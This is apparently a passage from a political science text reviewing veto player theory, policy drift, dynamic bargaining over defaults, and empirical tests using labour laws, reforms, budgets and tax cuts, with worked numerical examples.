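When a law has no such formula, its results can change without anyone amending it. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, calls this drift. He was responding to the view, associated with the political scientist Paul Pierson, that welfare states had remained stable because their programmes were popular and hard to cut. Hacker agreed that most American programmes had survived, but argued that they covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced, as jobs became less secure, more families had a single parent, and employers withdrew health insurance from low-paid workers.

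Opponents of a larger welfare state could benefit from these changes without repealing anything, by blocking the laws that would have kept protection up to date. Hacker's clearest case is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which Congress passed mainly to regulate pensions. A clause that hardly anyone noticed at the time exempted health plans from state regulation if employers paid for them directly. Until then, most plans had pooled medical risks across many firms. Companies now rushed to set up their own plans, which freed them from state rules and from sharing risks with other firms. To keep the exemption, employers only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which they did fairly easily.

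Hacker expects drift where a policy is hard to amend and the people who run it have little freedom to change how it works. If they have that freedom, they can redirect the policy from within, as employers did with tax-subsidised workplace benefits. Courts and agencies can sometimes do this too. If opponents can pass new laws but cannot repeal a popular old one, they may create a competing policy alongside it, as American conservatives did when they added tax breaks for private retirement accounts alongside Social Security. Open repeal or replacement is most likely when a policy has weak defenders and the political system makes it easy to pass laws. Hacker cites Tsebelis's theory to explain why passing laws was so difficult in the United States in the 1980s and 1990s.

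Many veto players make the text of a law stable, but they may make its results less stable, because they also block amendments that would offset a change in circumstances. This limits what veto player theory can claim about the stability of the status quo. A researcher who counts only new laws will miss changes in the results of existing ones.

It is harder to show that a particular case of drift was deliberate. Employers clearly defended the 1974 exemption, and a coalition of conservatives and affected industries defeated the health care reform of the early 1990s. For slower changes, such as rising divorce rates, there may have been no proposal to defeat. Hacker accepts that some drift is inadvertent and that a welfare state need not respond to every new risk. But he is right that anyone who likes where events are heading benefits from a veto over policy updates.

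### How a long deadlock can end in a large change

Suppose two veto players have ideal points at 2 and 6, and an existing rule produces an outcome of 4. If nobody changes the rule, circumstances push the outcome up by 1 each year. The table shows what could pass in each year, assuming the players have not acted before then and each judges a proposal only against that year's outcome.

| Year | Outcome of the unchanged rule | Winset | Proposal by the player at 2 | Proposal by the player at 6 |
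|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Empty | None | None |
| 1 | 5 | Empty | None | None |
| 2 | 6 | Empty | None | None |
| 3 | 7 | 5 to 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 to 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 3 to 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 10 | 2 to 10 | 2 | 6 |

For the first two years, drift benefits the player at 6, who vetoes every update. By year 2, this player has its ideal outcome without having passed a bill. Once the outcome exceeds 6, both players want to lower it.

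The longer the players take to agree, the larger the possible correction. In year 4 the outcome is 8, and the player at 6 accepts anything down to 4. If the player at 2 writes the bill, it proposes 4, and the outcome falls by 4. In year 6 the outcome could fall by 8, to the proposer's ideal point of 2. Years of deadlock can therefore contribute to a large, sudden change in a rule that has stood for decades.

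If the players could act the moment the outcome passed 6, the correction would be tiny. But legislation takes time, and the player at 2 may also delay on purpose. Suppose that this player controls the agenda and that a new rule would stop the drift. If it acts in year 3, the outcome will be 5 and will stay there, because 5 lies between the two ideal points. If it waits until year 6, the outcome will be 2. Compared with acting in year 3, waiting puts the outcome 2, 3 and 4 units farther from its ideal point in years 3, 4 and 5, a total of 9, and then 3 units closer every year from year 6. The gains equal the losses by the end of year 8, provided that this player still controls the agenda in year 6.

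The same player also has a reason to reject an offer that would improve the outcome immediately. If the player at 6 proposes 6 in year 3, both players would be better off than under the current outcome of 7. But accepting the offer would fix the outcome at 6, because the player at 6 could veto any later change.

### When today's policy becomes tomorrow's default

Dziuda and Loeper study this reluctance when circumstances fluctuate. Both parties in a legislature may want higher public spending during a recession and lower spending during a boom, but disagree in normal times. Conservatives may then refuse an increase during the recession because they expect liberals to veto a cut after it ends, and liberals may refuse a cut during the boom because they expect conservatives to veto a later increase.

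In each period of the model, two players choose between two policies, left and right. Changing the current policy requires both votes, and the policy they choose becomes the default for the next period. Each player prefers one policy as the default and votes against it only if the immediate benefit of the other policy is large enough.

In one example, the first player clearly prefers the right-hand policy on average, while the second prefers it only very slightly. Random events shift both players' preferences by the same amount in each period. Their preferences differ in 34 per cent of periods, but their votes differ in 77 per cent. The second player defends the left-hand policy even though she prefers the right-hand one on average, because the default matters only when the players disagree, and whenever they do, she is the one who wants the left-hand policy.

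This caution reinforces itself, because if each player expects the other to defend her favoured default, the current policy is likely to last longer, and having the right one in place matters more. In a similar example, where the second player leans slightly to the left on average, the players vote differently in 92 per cent of periods. As they become more patient, this share approaches 100 per cent, and policy stops responding to events.

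The published version, Dziuda and Loeper (2016), shows that under certain conditions this complete gridlock can occur between players with arbitrarily similar preferences, if they are patient enough. Tsebelis's claim that veto players with similar preferences can change policy more easily therefore holds for players who judge each proposal by its immediate effects, but it may not hold for those who care about their future bargaining position.

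Requiring more people to agree makes disagreement more likely, as in Tsebelis's model, and also gives each decisive player more reason to protect a favourable default. Under simple majority rule in the model, the same median voter can always change the policy back later, so she has no reason to worry about the default and votes for whatever she prefers at the time.

A rule that makes change harder in only one direction can backfire. Dziuda and Loeper cite an American budget rule that requires more votes to raise the deficit than to lower it. Democrats may refuse to cut the deficit in good times because they would struggle to raise it again in a recession. In a numerical example with three voters, the left-hand policy is in force 69 per cent of the time under simple majority rule. If moving to the left requires unanimity while moving to the right still requires a majority, that share falls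 to 55 per cent when the voters ignore the future, but rises to more than 99.9 per cent when they look ahead, because the median voter will hardly ever give up a policy that she may be unable to restore.

Dziuda and Loeper's model allows only two policies, so the players cannot settle on something in between or attach an expiry date to a temporary measure. They expect the main effect to hold with more options, as long as the players cannot pay each other. They favour automatic expiry clauses, which return policy to a fixed default and let everyone vote according to current conditions. A conservative could then support extra spending in a recession without having to win a later vote to end it. However, the parties will also disagree about the default, and a single default may suit some circumstances badly.

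In *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending*, Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2014) reach a more favourable conclusion about policies that continue without a new agreement. In their model, two parties divide a fixed budget in every period between a public good, which benefits both, and transfers to themselves. When they disagree, discretionary spending on the public good falls to zero, while mandatory spending continues at last period's level. Mandatory programmes lead to more spending on the public good because a high level today strengthens the bargaining position of the party in power if it loses control of the agenda tomorrow. Both parties expect to do better under mandatory programmes if they are patient, power changes hands often and their preferences are not too far apart.

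The two models differ in what the players are uncertain about. In Bowen and colleagues' model, the value of the public good is constant but the parties don't know who will have power, so a lasting default protects whichever party loses power. In Dziuda and Loeper's model, the right policy keeps changing, so a lasting default makes it harder to adjust. It seems reasonable to prefer continuing rules for needs that change little and expiry clauses for responses to temporary events. Many programmes serve both purposes. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) lets the parties' valuations change as well, and finds that mandatory programmes work better with some flexibility, such as expiry dates or payments that depend on circumstances.

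### Why a veto holder might give away the power to propose

A continuing default can also limit the value of a permanent veto. *Endogenous Limits on Veto Power in Dynamic Bargaining* (Sethi and Verriest 2025) considers three players who divide a fixed sum in every period. The last division remains in force unless two players, including the one with the veto, vote for a new one.

Suppose the veto holder has 20 units and the other two players, A and B, have 40 each. She could offer A 45 units, keep 55 and leave B with nothing. If A accepts, B's default becomes zero, so B would accept a single unit in a later period. The veto holder could then take 99 units and leave A with nothing.

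If A foresees this, she may reject the first bribe. B's 40 units protect her, because B will not help the veto holder for a trivial payment while he still has something to lose. A and B can therefore block the veto holder together, though neither has a veto. Sethi and Verriest find that A and B can continue to do so if they are patient and both start with large shares.

Surprisingly, the veto holder may end up with less if she is more likely to write the proposal. Chance decides who writes it in each period. According to a summary of an earlier version of the paper, Sethi and Verriest find that the veto holder can eventually take everything if her chance of being chosen is below a certain threshold. Above it, A and B may be able to keep part of the sum for good. The more often she proposes, the sooner a player who takes a bribe can expect to lose it, and the more reason A and B have to stay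 together.

A patient veto holder may therefore gain by letting the others make more of the proposals. Sethi and Verriest suggest that a powerful monarch might share control of the agenda with the nobility and the bourgeoisie for this reason. The example illustrates the result but isn't evidence about why any monarch did so. The result also depends on assuming that players will form coalitions when it benefits them, which selects one equilibrium out of several. Sethi and Verriest report that their model predicts the results of existing experiments better than earlier models do.

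### Reforms that people reject because they cannot tell who will gain

People can also keep a policy that most of them would be glad to have replaced. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, explain this with uncertainty about who will benefit. Suppose 60 per cent of workers are in a protected industry and 40 per cent in an export industry. Under free trade, every export worker would gain 0.2 units, as would the third of protected workers who moved successfully to the export industry. The other protected workers would lose 0.2 units each. In total, 60 per cent of all workers would gain.

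If everyone knew who the winners were, the reform would pass. But if the protected workers know only that one in three of them will gain, each expects

⅓ × 0.2 − ⅔ × 0.2 = −0.067

All of them vote against the reform, and they are a majority. They are rational and not afraid of risk, and everyone accepts that the country as a whole would gain.

Uncertainty can also help a bad reform pass. In a second example, 90 per cent of workers are in the protected industry. Each expects a small gain of 0.015, but after the reform 70 per cent of all workers turn out to have lost, and they can then vote to repeal it. When voters reject a good reform, however, nobody finds out who would have gained, so voters reject it again the next time. Fernandez and Rodrik argue that this asymmetry favours the status quo.

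An expiry clause would not solve the problem in the first example. A one-year trial would reveal the winners, who would then be numerous enough to make the reform permanent. The protected workers can foresee this, and each still expects to lose, so they would vote against the trial too. If the protected industry had a veto over renewal, its members would know they could end the reform, but they would still expect to lose during the trial year.

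Fernandez and Rodrik cite trade reforms in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments imposed these reforms against the wishes of business, which later became the reforms' strongest defender. This fits the theory, although business opinion may also have shifted because the reforms drove the losing firms out of the market.

Ciccone (1998), in *Resistance to reform*, uses the same trade model to argue that uncertainty may make reforms more likely to pass and to last. A majority that would lose a little may support a reform if each member has some chance of a large gain. Once the reform is in force, people move into the activities that benefit from it and then vote to keep it, so repeal is less certain than Fernandez and Rodrik's second example suggests. Whether uncertainty about individual gains protects the status quo therefore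 depends on whether the typical member of a decisive group expects to lose.

### Waiting for the other side to pay

In some deadlocks, everyone agrees the current policy has to end but disagrees about who will pay for the change. Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, ask why governments run large deficits and tolerate high inflation for years, knowing they will eventually have to stop. They explain the delay as a war of attrition, a model biologists developed for two animals fighting over a prize. Each side keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give up first.

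In *Who Adjusts and When?*, Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) restate the model with two groups that can each veto a plan to balance the budget. The group that gives in first pays more than half of the cost. Each group knows how much it suffers from delay, but not how much the other does.

If the plan requires 100 billion in taxes, and the group that gives in pays 70 billion while the other pays 30 billion, winning is worth 40 billion. If another month of inflation costs a group 2 billion, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance that the other side will give in during that month is above 5 per cent. As the months pass without a concession, each group learns that its opponent is tougher than it had hoped. Eventually the group that suffers more from delay gives in and accepts terms it could have had at the start.

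The delay would end if the groups knew each other's costs, because the weaker one would give in immediately, since it would lose anyway. It would also end if they had to share the taxes equally, because neither would gain by waiting. But the model assumes the unequal division, so it does not explain why the groups cannot agree to split the cost.

France in the 1920s shows how hard it can be to compromise over taxes. When it became clear that German reparations would not cover the deficit, the parties agreed that taxes had to rise. In the autumn of 1922 a centrist finance minister proposed raising everyone's income tax by 20 per cent. Conservatives opposed this because they wanted higher indirect taxes, which fell mostly on the poor, and Socialists because they wanted a tax on capital and a more progressive income tax. Eighteen months of inaction followed, with rising inflation and capital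 flight. Raymond Poincaré ended the crisis in 1926 with a programme that closely resembled the one he had tried in 1924, and most of the burden fell on the working class. In Britain, where the Conservatives were dominant, the government dealt with its post-war deficit quickly and on terms that suited Conservative voters.

In a case like this the winset is not empty, because every group would be better off under several of the available plans. Tsebelis's model therefore predicts that change is possible, but not how long it will take. A veto is also worth more to the group that can bear the deadlock longer, even if the groups have the same formal powers.

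A crisis should shorten the wait for agreement by making delay more harmful. Alesina and colleagues tested this with data on developed and developing countries from 1960 to 2003, counting a deficit above 4.75 per cent of national income as a crisis. A year later, the deficit had fallen by an average of 1.5 percentage points in parliamentary systems and by 1.9 points more than that in presidential ones. The estimated fall was also larger where the executive faced fewer constraints, at about 3.6 points for the least constrained executives and 1.2 points for the most constrained. Part of the fall would probably have happened anyway, since unusually high deficits tend to come down, but that alone does not explain the differences between governments.

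The result for constraints fits veto player theory well, but the result for presidents fits less easily. Alesina and colleagues expected presidents to act faster because they saw presidents as strong executives who are hard to block. Tsebelis usually counts a president and a legislature as separate veto players, which should make action slower. A president's effect may depend on whether he can act by decree or needs the legislature's consent, which a simple division into presidential and parliamentary systems does not capture.

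The evidence that time alone ends a deadlock is weaker. Alesina and colleagues cite a study by Javier Hamann and Alessandro Prati, which did not find that governments became more likely to end high inflation the longer it lasted. One possible reason is that countries adapt. If wages and contracts rise automatically with prices, inflation does less harm, and each side can hold out for longer. Foreign aid can have the same effect when it benefits all the competing groups.

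## Evidence from legislation, taxes and budgets

Most tests of veto player theory use economic data such as budgets, taxes and inflation. Only a few directly examine whether governments pass fewer important laws when their veto players' preferences are further apart. For such a test, researchers need a list of important laws, because the theory makes no prediction about trivial ones. They also need to know who had a veto and what they wanted, which is usually harder to find out.

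### Labour laws in fifteen countries

In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) studied laws and government decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991. He used an International Labour Organization database and an encyclopaedia of labour law. According to *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017), the study covered 75 significant laws.

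He tested the prediction that governments whose veto players span a wider ideological range pass fewer significant laws, averaging over all possible positions of the status quo. He did not try to locate the status quo because a single law may change rules that different governments may have set in different laws. A law on workers' health, for example, may change the rules on accidents, compensation and maternity leave.

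The data fitted this prediction, even after Tsebelis controlled for each government's duration and its ideological distance from its predecessor. The effect was modest. According to Ganghof, the most divided government passed about one fewer labour law than a single-party government.

Ganghof objects that the result depends heavily on four exceptional governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Without them, the relationship is not statistically significant. Three of the four were in office for a very long time, which gave them more time to pass laws. The control for duration should remove some of this effect, but a result that depends so heavily on four governments is weak support for a general theory.

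A wider ideological range was associated with fewer laws in every type of government, but the relationship was statistically significant only for minimal winning cabinets, which would lose their majority if any party left. The sample included too few governments of other types to tell whether the theory failed for them.

Angelova and colleagues summarise other studies of legislation, which had mixed results. Amie Kreppel found that Italian governments with more parties passed fewer laws, but she did not separate important laws from minor ones. A study of Ireland from 1949 to 2000 found that ideological range had only a marginal effect, and a study of 17 countries' ratification of 52 international labour conventions found no support for the theory. *Constraining Ministerial Power* (Becher 2009), which covers labour market reforms in twenty democracies, offers more favourable evidence. Becher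 assumes that each minister controls the agenda in her own field, and finds that veto players limit her ability to use that control.

### A test with 5,600 reforms

Angelova and colleagues collected about 5,600 reform measures in social, labour, economic and tax policy from thirteen West European countries, covering about 1985 to 2005. Research assistants read more than 1,000 country reports, mostly from the Economist Intelligence Unit, and used OECD surveys to add reforms that the Unit's reports had missed.

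The assistants recorded only concrete changes. They would ignore a statement that the government had begun to fight unemployment, but they would count a new five-day qualification period for unemployment benefit as one reform. They counted each measure in a package separately. For example, one part of Germany's Hartz labour market reforms counted as two reforms because it increased job subsidies for older unemployed people and relaxed their employment protection.

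The study used party manifestos to place each governing party on a left-right scale. It measured a government's ideological range as the distance between its leftmost and rightmost parties. It estimated the status quo as the average position of the governments in office during the previous four years, on the assumption that governments move policy towards their own positions. The main analysis compared years within the same country, so lasting differences between countries, such as their electoral systems, could not produce the result. The analysis left out presidents and second chambers, so it mainly tests whether coalition parties act as veto players.

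Across all governments, ideological range had no detectable effect. The estimated effect of an extra unit of range was 0.3 fewer reforms a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 fewer to 0.7 more. The average was 17.7 reforms a year.

The result changed when Angelova and colleagues separated minimal winning cabinets from the rest. The table shows the estimates from that analysis.

| Factor | Change in reforms per year | 95 per cent interval |
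|---|---|---|
| Recession | +3.4 | +1.1 to +5.7 |
| Unemployment above 11.6 per cent | +3.3 | +0.1 to +6.4 |
| One more unit between the government and the status quo | +1.9 | +0.7 to +3.1 |
| One more unit of ideological range, minimal winning cabinets | −1.7 | −2.7 to −0.8 |
| One more unit of ideological range, other cabinets | +0.5 | −0.7 to +1.7 |

Among minimal winning cabinets, a very divided coalition made 5.6 fewer reforms a year than a government with no ideological range, a difference of about a third of the average. This is a much larger effect than one labour law per government. Reforms increased with distance from the status quo, and a government very far from its predecessors made 4.4 more a year than one very close to them.

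The importance of recessions and distance from the status quo is compatible with veto player theory. A recession can turn a policy that some parties wanted to keep into one that they all want to replace, which moves the status quo out of the core. Angelova and colleagues similarly warn against treating distance from the status quo and ideological range as rival explanations, because the first measures the demand for change and the second measures an obstacle to it.

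The finding for minimal winning cabinets is the best evidence for the theory in this study, but it improves predictions of reforms only slightly. On a standard measure of fit that penalises extra variables, where lower is better, the model with separate effects scored 1,994 and a model without ideological range scored 1,995. A coalition's ideological divisions help to explain its reforms, but most of the variation from year to year has other causes.

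Counting reforms also ignores their size. Making a small change to a benefit and abolishing it would each count as one reform. If divided coalitions make smaller changes as well as fewer, as Tsebelis expects, the count understates the effect of division. It could also overstate that effect, since a government looks more active when it splits the same change into more measures.

### Surplus partners and opposition parties

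These results bear on an old dispute about who has a veto. Tsebelis counts every party in government and no party outside it. He includes surplus parties, which the coalition does not need for its majority, as in Italy's five-party governments. He counts them because they could resign over a lost vote. The political scientist Kaare Strøm doubts that this threat is always credible. A small, extreme surplus party may have nowhere better to go, and the government will keep its majority if that party leaves.

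Suppose parties A, B and C govern together with 40, 15 and 5 per cent of the seats, so that A and B have a majority without C. On a scale from 0 to 10, their ideal points are 4, 6 and 10, and the status quo is 8. A and B both want to move policy to the left. If C has a veto, policy cannot change. A researcher who follows Tsebelis's rule would record an ideological range of 6 for this government. If Strøm is right, however, A and B can ignore C, and the range that matters is only 2.

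Minority governments raise the opposite problem, because they need votes from parties that the rule leaves out. Tsebelis argues that these governments are usually in the political centre and control the agenda. They can therefore pass bills with help from the left on one issue and from the right on another, without conceding much. This assumes that an opposition party will vote for any bill it prefers to the status quo.

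Ganghof and Bräuninger, in *Government Status and Legislative Behaviour*, drop that assumption. In their model, a party also cares about how a new law will affect its votes and its chances of office. If xᵢ is the party's ideal point, x₀ the status quo and x the new policy, the party's benefit from passing the law is

−|x − xᵢ| + σ|x₀ − xᵢ| − γ|x − xᵢ|

The first term is the ordinary loss from a policy that differs from its ideal point. The second is the credit it gets for replacing a policy it disliked, and the third is the political cost of supporting something far from its own programme. If nothing passes, the party gets −|x₀ − xᵢ|. It therefore accepts the law if

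|x − xᵢ| < ρ|x₀ − xᵢ|, where ρ = (1 + σ)/(1 + γ)

The sacrifice ratio, ρ, equals one in Tsebelis's model. Ganghof and Bräuninger expect it to be highest for governing parties, because voters hold them responsible for getting things done. They expect it to be lowest for opposition parties that hope to govern next, because these parties get little credit for a law and have a reason to deny the government a success.

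Suppose the top tax rate is 50 per cent, a minority government wants 46 per cent and an opposition party wants 30 per cent. The government accepts anything between 42 and 50. In Tsebelis's model, the opposition accepts anything between 10 and 50, so the government can propose 46 and win. If the opposition's sacrifice ratio is 0.5, it accepts only rates between 20 and 40. The rate then stays at 50 per cent, although both parties want to cut it.

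Something similar happened in Denmark, where Poul Schlüter's centre-right minority governments of 1982 to 1993 often needed the support of the Progress Party, which opposed high taxes. The party refused to support many proposals that would have moved policy closer to what it wanted. At the end of 1983 it withdrew from a budget agreement, and the government fell after only 16 months in office.

Ganghof and Bräuninger contrast the Danish coalitions with Finland's, which were often more diverse. On a 20-point scale of views on taxes and spending, the Danish coalitions spanned at most 5.6 points, while the Finnish ones spanned between 3.5 and 11.1. Yet after 1977 Finnish governments formally resigned only after elections. From 1995, the Left-Wing Alliance and the Greens governed with conservatives. A Green politician called the coalition's programme a catastrophe in many respects, but said of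 power that "when it is [offered], one has to grab it".

A sacrifice ratio above one would explain this willingness to accept a bad programme, but Strøm's argument also fits the case. The prime minister, Paavo Lipponen, included both small left-wing parties so that neither could block the government alone. They may have accepted losses because they valued office, because they had no veto, or both.

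In the 1990s, Germany's opposition Social Democrats used their strength in the Bundesrat, the second chamber, to stop a major tax reform. In the Australian Senate, by contrast, the decisive votes often belonged to small parties that had almost no chance of entering government and so had no reason to deny the government a success. The Australian Democrats opposed a new goods and services tax in 1998, but after the government won the election, they accepted the tax in return for changes such as an exemption for basic food.

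These cases make it hard to maintain that opposition parties care only about policy. Ganghof and Bräuninger do not estimate sacrifice ratios, however, so the cases do not provide a way to predict how a party will behave. They suggest that a researcher with precise data on preferences could infer a party's ratio from its votes. Using that ratio to explain the same votes would be circular, so the researcher would have to estimate it from some votes and test it on others.

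The thirteen-country study cannot be used to choose between these explanations either, because it combines minority governments with oversized coalitions. Tsebelis's rule may count too many veto players in an oversized coalition and too few under a minority government. Angelova and colleagues cite work on minority governments by Luigi Curini and Francesco Zucchini, whose model performed considerably better when they counted the opposition parties that supported a minority cabinet as veto players.

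### Collective and competitive vetoes

In 1998, Vicki Birchfield and Markus Crepaz proposed a different distinction, between collective and competitive veto points. Collective veto points arise where parties share power and responsibility, and competitive ones arise where separate institutions can obstruct each other. Jahn (2013) explains in *The Veto Player Approach in Macro-Comparative Politics* that their measure of collective veto points combines proportional elections, the number of parties in parliament and the extent of organised bargaining with interest groups. The competitive veto points are federalism and second chambers.

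Birchfield and Crepaz argue that more collective veto points lead to more redistribution. Their claim is about the direction of policy, which Tsebelis's theory does not predict.

The classification is difficult to apply. Ganghof points out that a pivotal opposition party counts as collective in Denmark's single chamber but as competitive in Australia's Senate, although Crepaz does not explain why such a party should behave differently in the two chambers. Crepaz also classifies proportional elections as collective, while another political scientist, Uwe Wagschal, classifies them as competitive.

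Jahn adds that Crepaz's two measures are identical to Lijphart's two dimensions of democracy. Countries with many collective veto points are therefore the ones Lijphart calls consensus democracies. If they redistribute more, the cause could be a habit of compromise, strong trade unions or something else these countries share, rather than the veto points.

### Do vetoes cause deficits or preserve them?

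Budgets are easier to study than laws because governments adopt one every year and report it in numbers. But budgets are also the subject of a rival argument, that governments with many parties spend and borrow too much.

Suppose three parties govern together, and each wants a programme that costs 12 billion and is worth 8 billion to its own supporters. If each party's supporters pay a third of all taxes, they pay 4 billion towards their own programme and make a net gain of 4 billion, so every party asks for its programme. If the government adopts all three, each group receives benefits worth 8 billion and pays 12 billion in taxes. A single party that represented everybody would reject all three. If the government borrows the money instead, the same incentives lead to a deficit.

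Veto player theory predicts that a coalition will struggle to change the budget, whatever its level. Blais, Kim and Foucault (2010) trace the two predictions to different ideas of what coalition parties do. The spending argument assumes that each minister wants a larger budget, while Tsebelis assumes that each party can veto the general direction of policy. In the example, every party would be better off with no programmes than with all three, so any party that could veto the whole budget would have a reason to do so. The correct prediction may therefore depend on whether each party controls its own ministries or the parties jointly control the total budget.

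Several studies support the prediction of stability. Angelova and colleagues report that Tsebelis and Eric Chang, studying nineteen OECD countries from 1973 to 1990, found fewer budget changes where veto players were further apart. Kathleen Bawn found a similar pattern in Germany, where spending on programmes that the Social Democrats favoured rose significantly after they joined a coalition with the Christian Democrats in 1966. It did not rise again in 1969, when the Social Democrats became the larger party in a coalition with the Free Democrats, who in Bawn's account wanted to limit spending.

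These studies show that vetoes can keep spending from changing, but they do not directly test whether vetoes cause deficits. For that, Tsebelis relies on Robert Franzese, who found that rich countries with many veto players tended to keep running high deficits if their debts were high, as in Italy, and low deficits if their debts were low, as in Switzerland. Countries with single-party governments could have high or low deficits regardless of their debts.

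High debt leads to high deficits partly because the government has to pay interest on it. This cannot explain the whole pattern, since single-party governments also pay interest, and the comparison with them supports Tsebelis. Switzerland alone is less decisive than he suggests, because many veto players could still make deficits more likely without always causing them.

Daniel Treisman found a similar pattern in inflation among 87 countries in the 1970s and 1980s. Federal systems tended to keep inflation low in developed countries and high in developing ones. Tsebelis treats this as decisive evidence for his theory and against the rival spending argument. But Treisman uses both to explain the pattern. He attributes the high inflation of many developing countries partly to deficit spending that "collective action problems fostered", and argues that federalism then kept it in place. The spending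 argument could thus explain why a country first runs a deficit, and veto player theory why the deficit is hard to remove.

### Tax cuts after 1986

In 1986 the United States cut tax rates for companies and high earners, which put pressure on other rich countries to do the same. Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger compared how far these countries had cut their rates by 1990 and found larger cuts in those with one veto player than in those with more. Tsebelis cites this finding as support for his theory.

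Some of the largest cuts came from Labour governments in Australia and New Zealand. Tsebelis notes that these parties did not in principle favour lower taxes for the rich, but that their ideology no longer mattered once they had decided on cuts. Ganghof replies that this leaves out the main thing to explain, which is why they decided on cuts. He thinks the American reform changed finance ministers' beliefs about what high tax rates would do to their economies, so left-wing and right-wing governments came to want similar tax policies even though their aims still differed.

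If the shock changed the preferences of governments in different countries, it may also have changed those of veto players within each country. Suppose the corporate tax rate is 50 per cent. A left-wing party wants to keep it there and a right-wing party wants 40 per cent, so the two are deadlocked. After the shock, the left-wing party wants 42 per cent and the right-wing party wants 35 per cent. Both now accept any rate between 34 and 50 per cent, and the right-wing party could get the 35 per cent it wants if it wrote the proposal.

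There are two veto players both before and after the shock. Whether they prevent a large cut depends on whether one of them still wants a rate close to 50 per cent, which cannot be learned by counting them. Ganghof cites his own research as evidence that preferences did converge in this way, making the number of veto players irrelevant. One of his examples is Australia, where the government needed the Senate's approval to pass tax laws but still made large cuts.

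His argument undermines the use of these tax cuts as evidence for the theory, because Hallerberg and Basinger's comparison assumes that the demand for reform was about the same everywhere. They had no direct measure of what each party wanted after 1986. His argument does not refute the theory, which predicts large changes when all the veto players want to move far in the same direction.

### Measuring preferences

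Researchers usually infer those wishes from expert surveys or party manifestos. Ganghof thinks these sources mostly capture a party's general outlook, which may be a poor guide to its position on a particular law. A party's place on a left-right scale gives some indication of how much it would like the state to spend, but much less of the corporate tax rate it would accept in a given year.

Estimates of the same parties' positions can differ greatly between data sources. Tsebelis used expert judgements that did not change over time. Jahn points out that Tsebelis lacked data on Swiss parties and used the positions of Finnish ones instead. Jahn replaced the expert judgements with positions from manifestos, which change with each election. For the countries and years that both indices cover, the correlation between them was only 0.58, so each accounts for about a third of the variation in the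 other.

Other indices agree less closely. Tsebelis's index has a correlation of 0.40 with one version of Henisz's measure of political constraint and 0.19 with another version that also includes courts and regional governments. Henisz uses hypothetical preferences, while Tsebelis uses estimates for real parties. Jahn concludes that a study using Henisz's index cannot count as a test of Tsebelis's theory. He also argues that his own index is more accurate, partly because it agrees best with Tsebelis's, but agreement with a flawed measure is weak evidence of accuracy.

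With so many indices available, a researcher can also find support for a theory by chance. Ganghof's example is an index of constitutional structure by Evelyne Huber and colleagues, which weights strong federalism and strong second chambers twice as heavily as some other vetoes. This weighting raises the scores of the United States and Switzerland, the two countries that best fit Huber and her colleagues' argument about the welfare state, and Ganghof finds no clear theoretical reason for it.

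Even with better data on preferences, there would still be a selection problem, because parties know who has a veto when they choose their coalition partners. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) find that a coalition is more likely to form if it controls restrictive veto institutions, such as a powerful second chamber. A chamber that never blocks a bill may therefore have had a large effect on which parties entered government. A study that takes the government as given will miss this effect.

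Ganghof goes further and doubts that Tsebelis's study of labour laws could have refuted the theory. He thinks that if the study had found no effect, most people would have blamed its crude measure of preferences. If so, finding an effect gives the theory little support. He suggests treating the theory as a framework that needs further assumptions about preferences before it yields testable claims.

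This is persuasive for the 1999 study alone, but less so for the later evidence. Angelova and colleagues used a different measure of preferences and a much larger sample, and they reported that the general version of the theory failed but that the predicted effect appeared in minimal winning cabinets. Strøm had already questioned whether surplus parties have vetoes, and Tsebelis's own data had shown a significant effect only in minimal winning cabinets, so limiting the theory to them is less likely to be an after-the-fact excuse. The theory's prediction for these cabinets has passed two tests it could have failed. To make a similar claim about minority governments and oversized coalitions, its defenders would have to state which parties have a veto before looking at the laws.

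## Constitutional rigidity, courts and the breakdown of deadlocked systems

People who cannot change a policy by passing a law may instead try to amend the constitution, go to court, bring down the government or replace the constitution.

In the *Introduction* to *Changing the Rules*, Tsebelis (2025) sorts political change into three levels. At the first level, legislators pass ordinary laws, and judges interpret those laws and the constitution. At the second, political actors amend the constitution under its own rules. At the third, they replace it through a procedure it does not contain, such as a negotiated agreement, a revolution or a coup. Each level is more difficult than the one before, and Tsebelis expects people to move to a harder level only when the easier one has proved inadequate.

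The level of a change depends on the procedure used to make it, regardless of its importance. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the United States Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in schools. The ruling mattered more than most laws, but it belongs to the first level because the Court was interpreting the existing constitution. Mexico's constitutional amendments belong to the second level, although most of them are trivial.

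People can pursue the same aim through a constitutional amendment or an ordinary law. Supporters of the Equal Rights Amendment for American women first introduced it in 1923 and got it through both chambers of Congress by 1972, but too few states ratified it before the deadline. Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at the tyre company Goodyear, later discovered she earned much less than her male colleagues. She lost in the Supreme Court because the law gave her only 180 days to sue after the original discrimination. In 2009 Congress passed an ordinary law that let workers count the 180 days from their latest pay cheque.

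### Measuring how hard a constitution is to amend

Amendment rules create their own veto players and often require larger majorities than ordinary laws do. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, a chapter of the same book, defines the constitutional core as the set of provisions that nobody can amend, given the rules and what the actors want.

Suppose seven legislators have ideal points at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 7, and an amendment needs five votes. Provisions between 3 and 5 are stuck. After an election, legislators 1 and 2 stay where they are, legislator 3 moves to 3.5, and the other four move far to the right. Most of the parliament now wants a very different constitution, but only provisions between 3 and 3.5 have become amendable, because the reformers still need legislator 3. If an amendment needed six votes, they would also need legislator 2, who has not moved, so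 no stuck provision would become amendable.

Tsebelis builds his rigidity index from the amendment rules alone because nobody has comparable data on what politicians in a hundred countries want from their constitutions. He adds the vote shares an amendment needs in each elected body. A simple majority in one chamber counts as 0.5, a two-thirds majority counts as 0.67, and a referendum adds 0.5.

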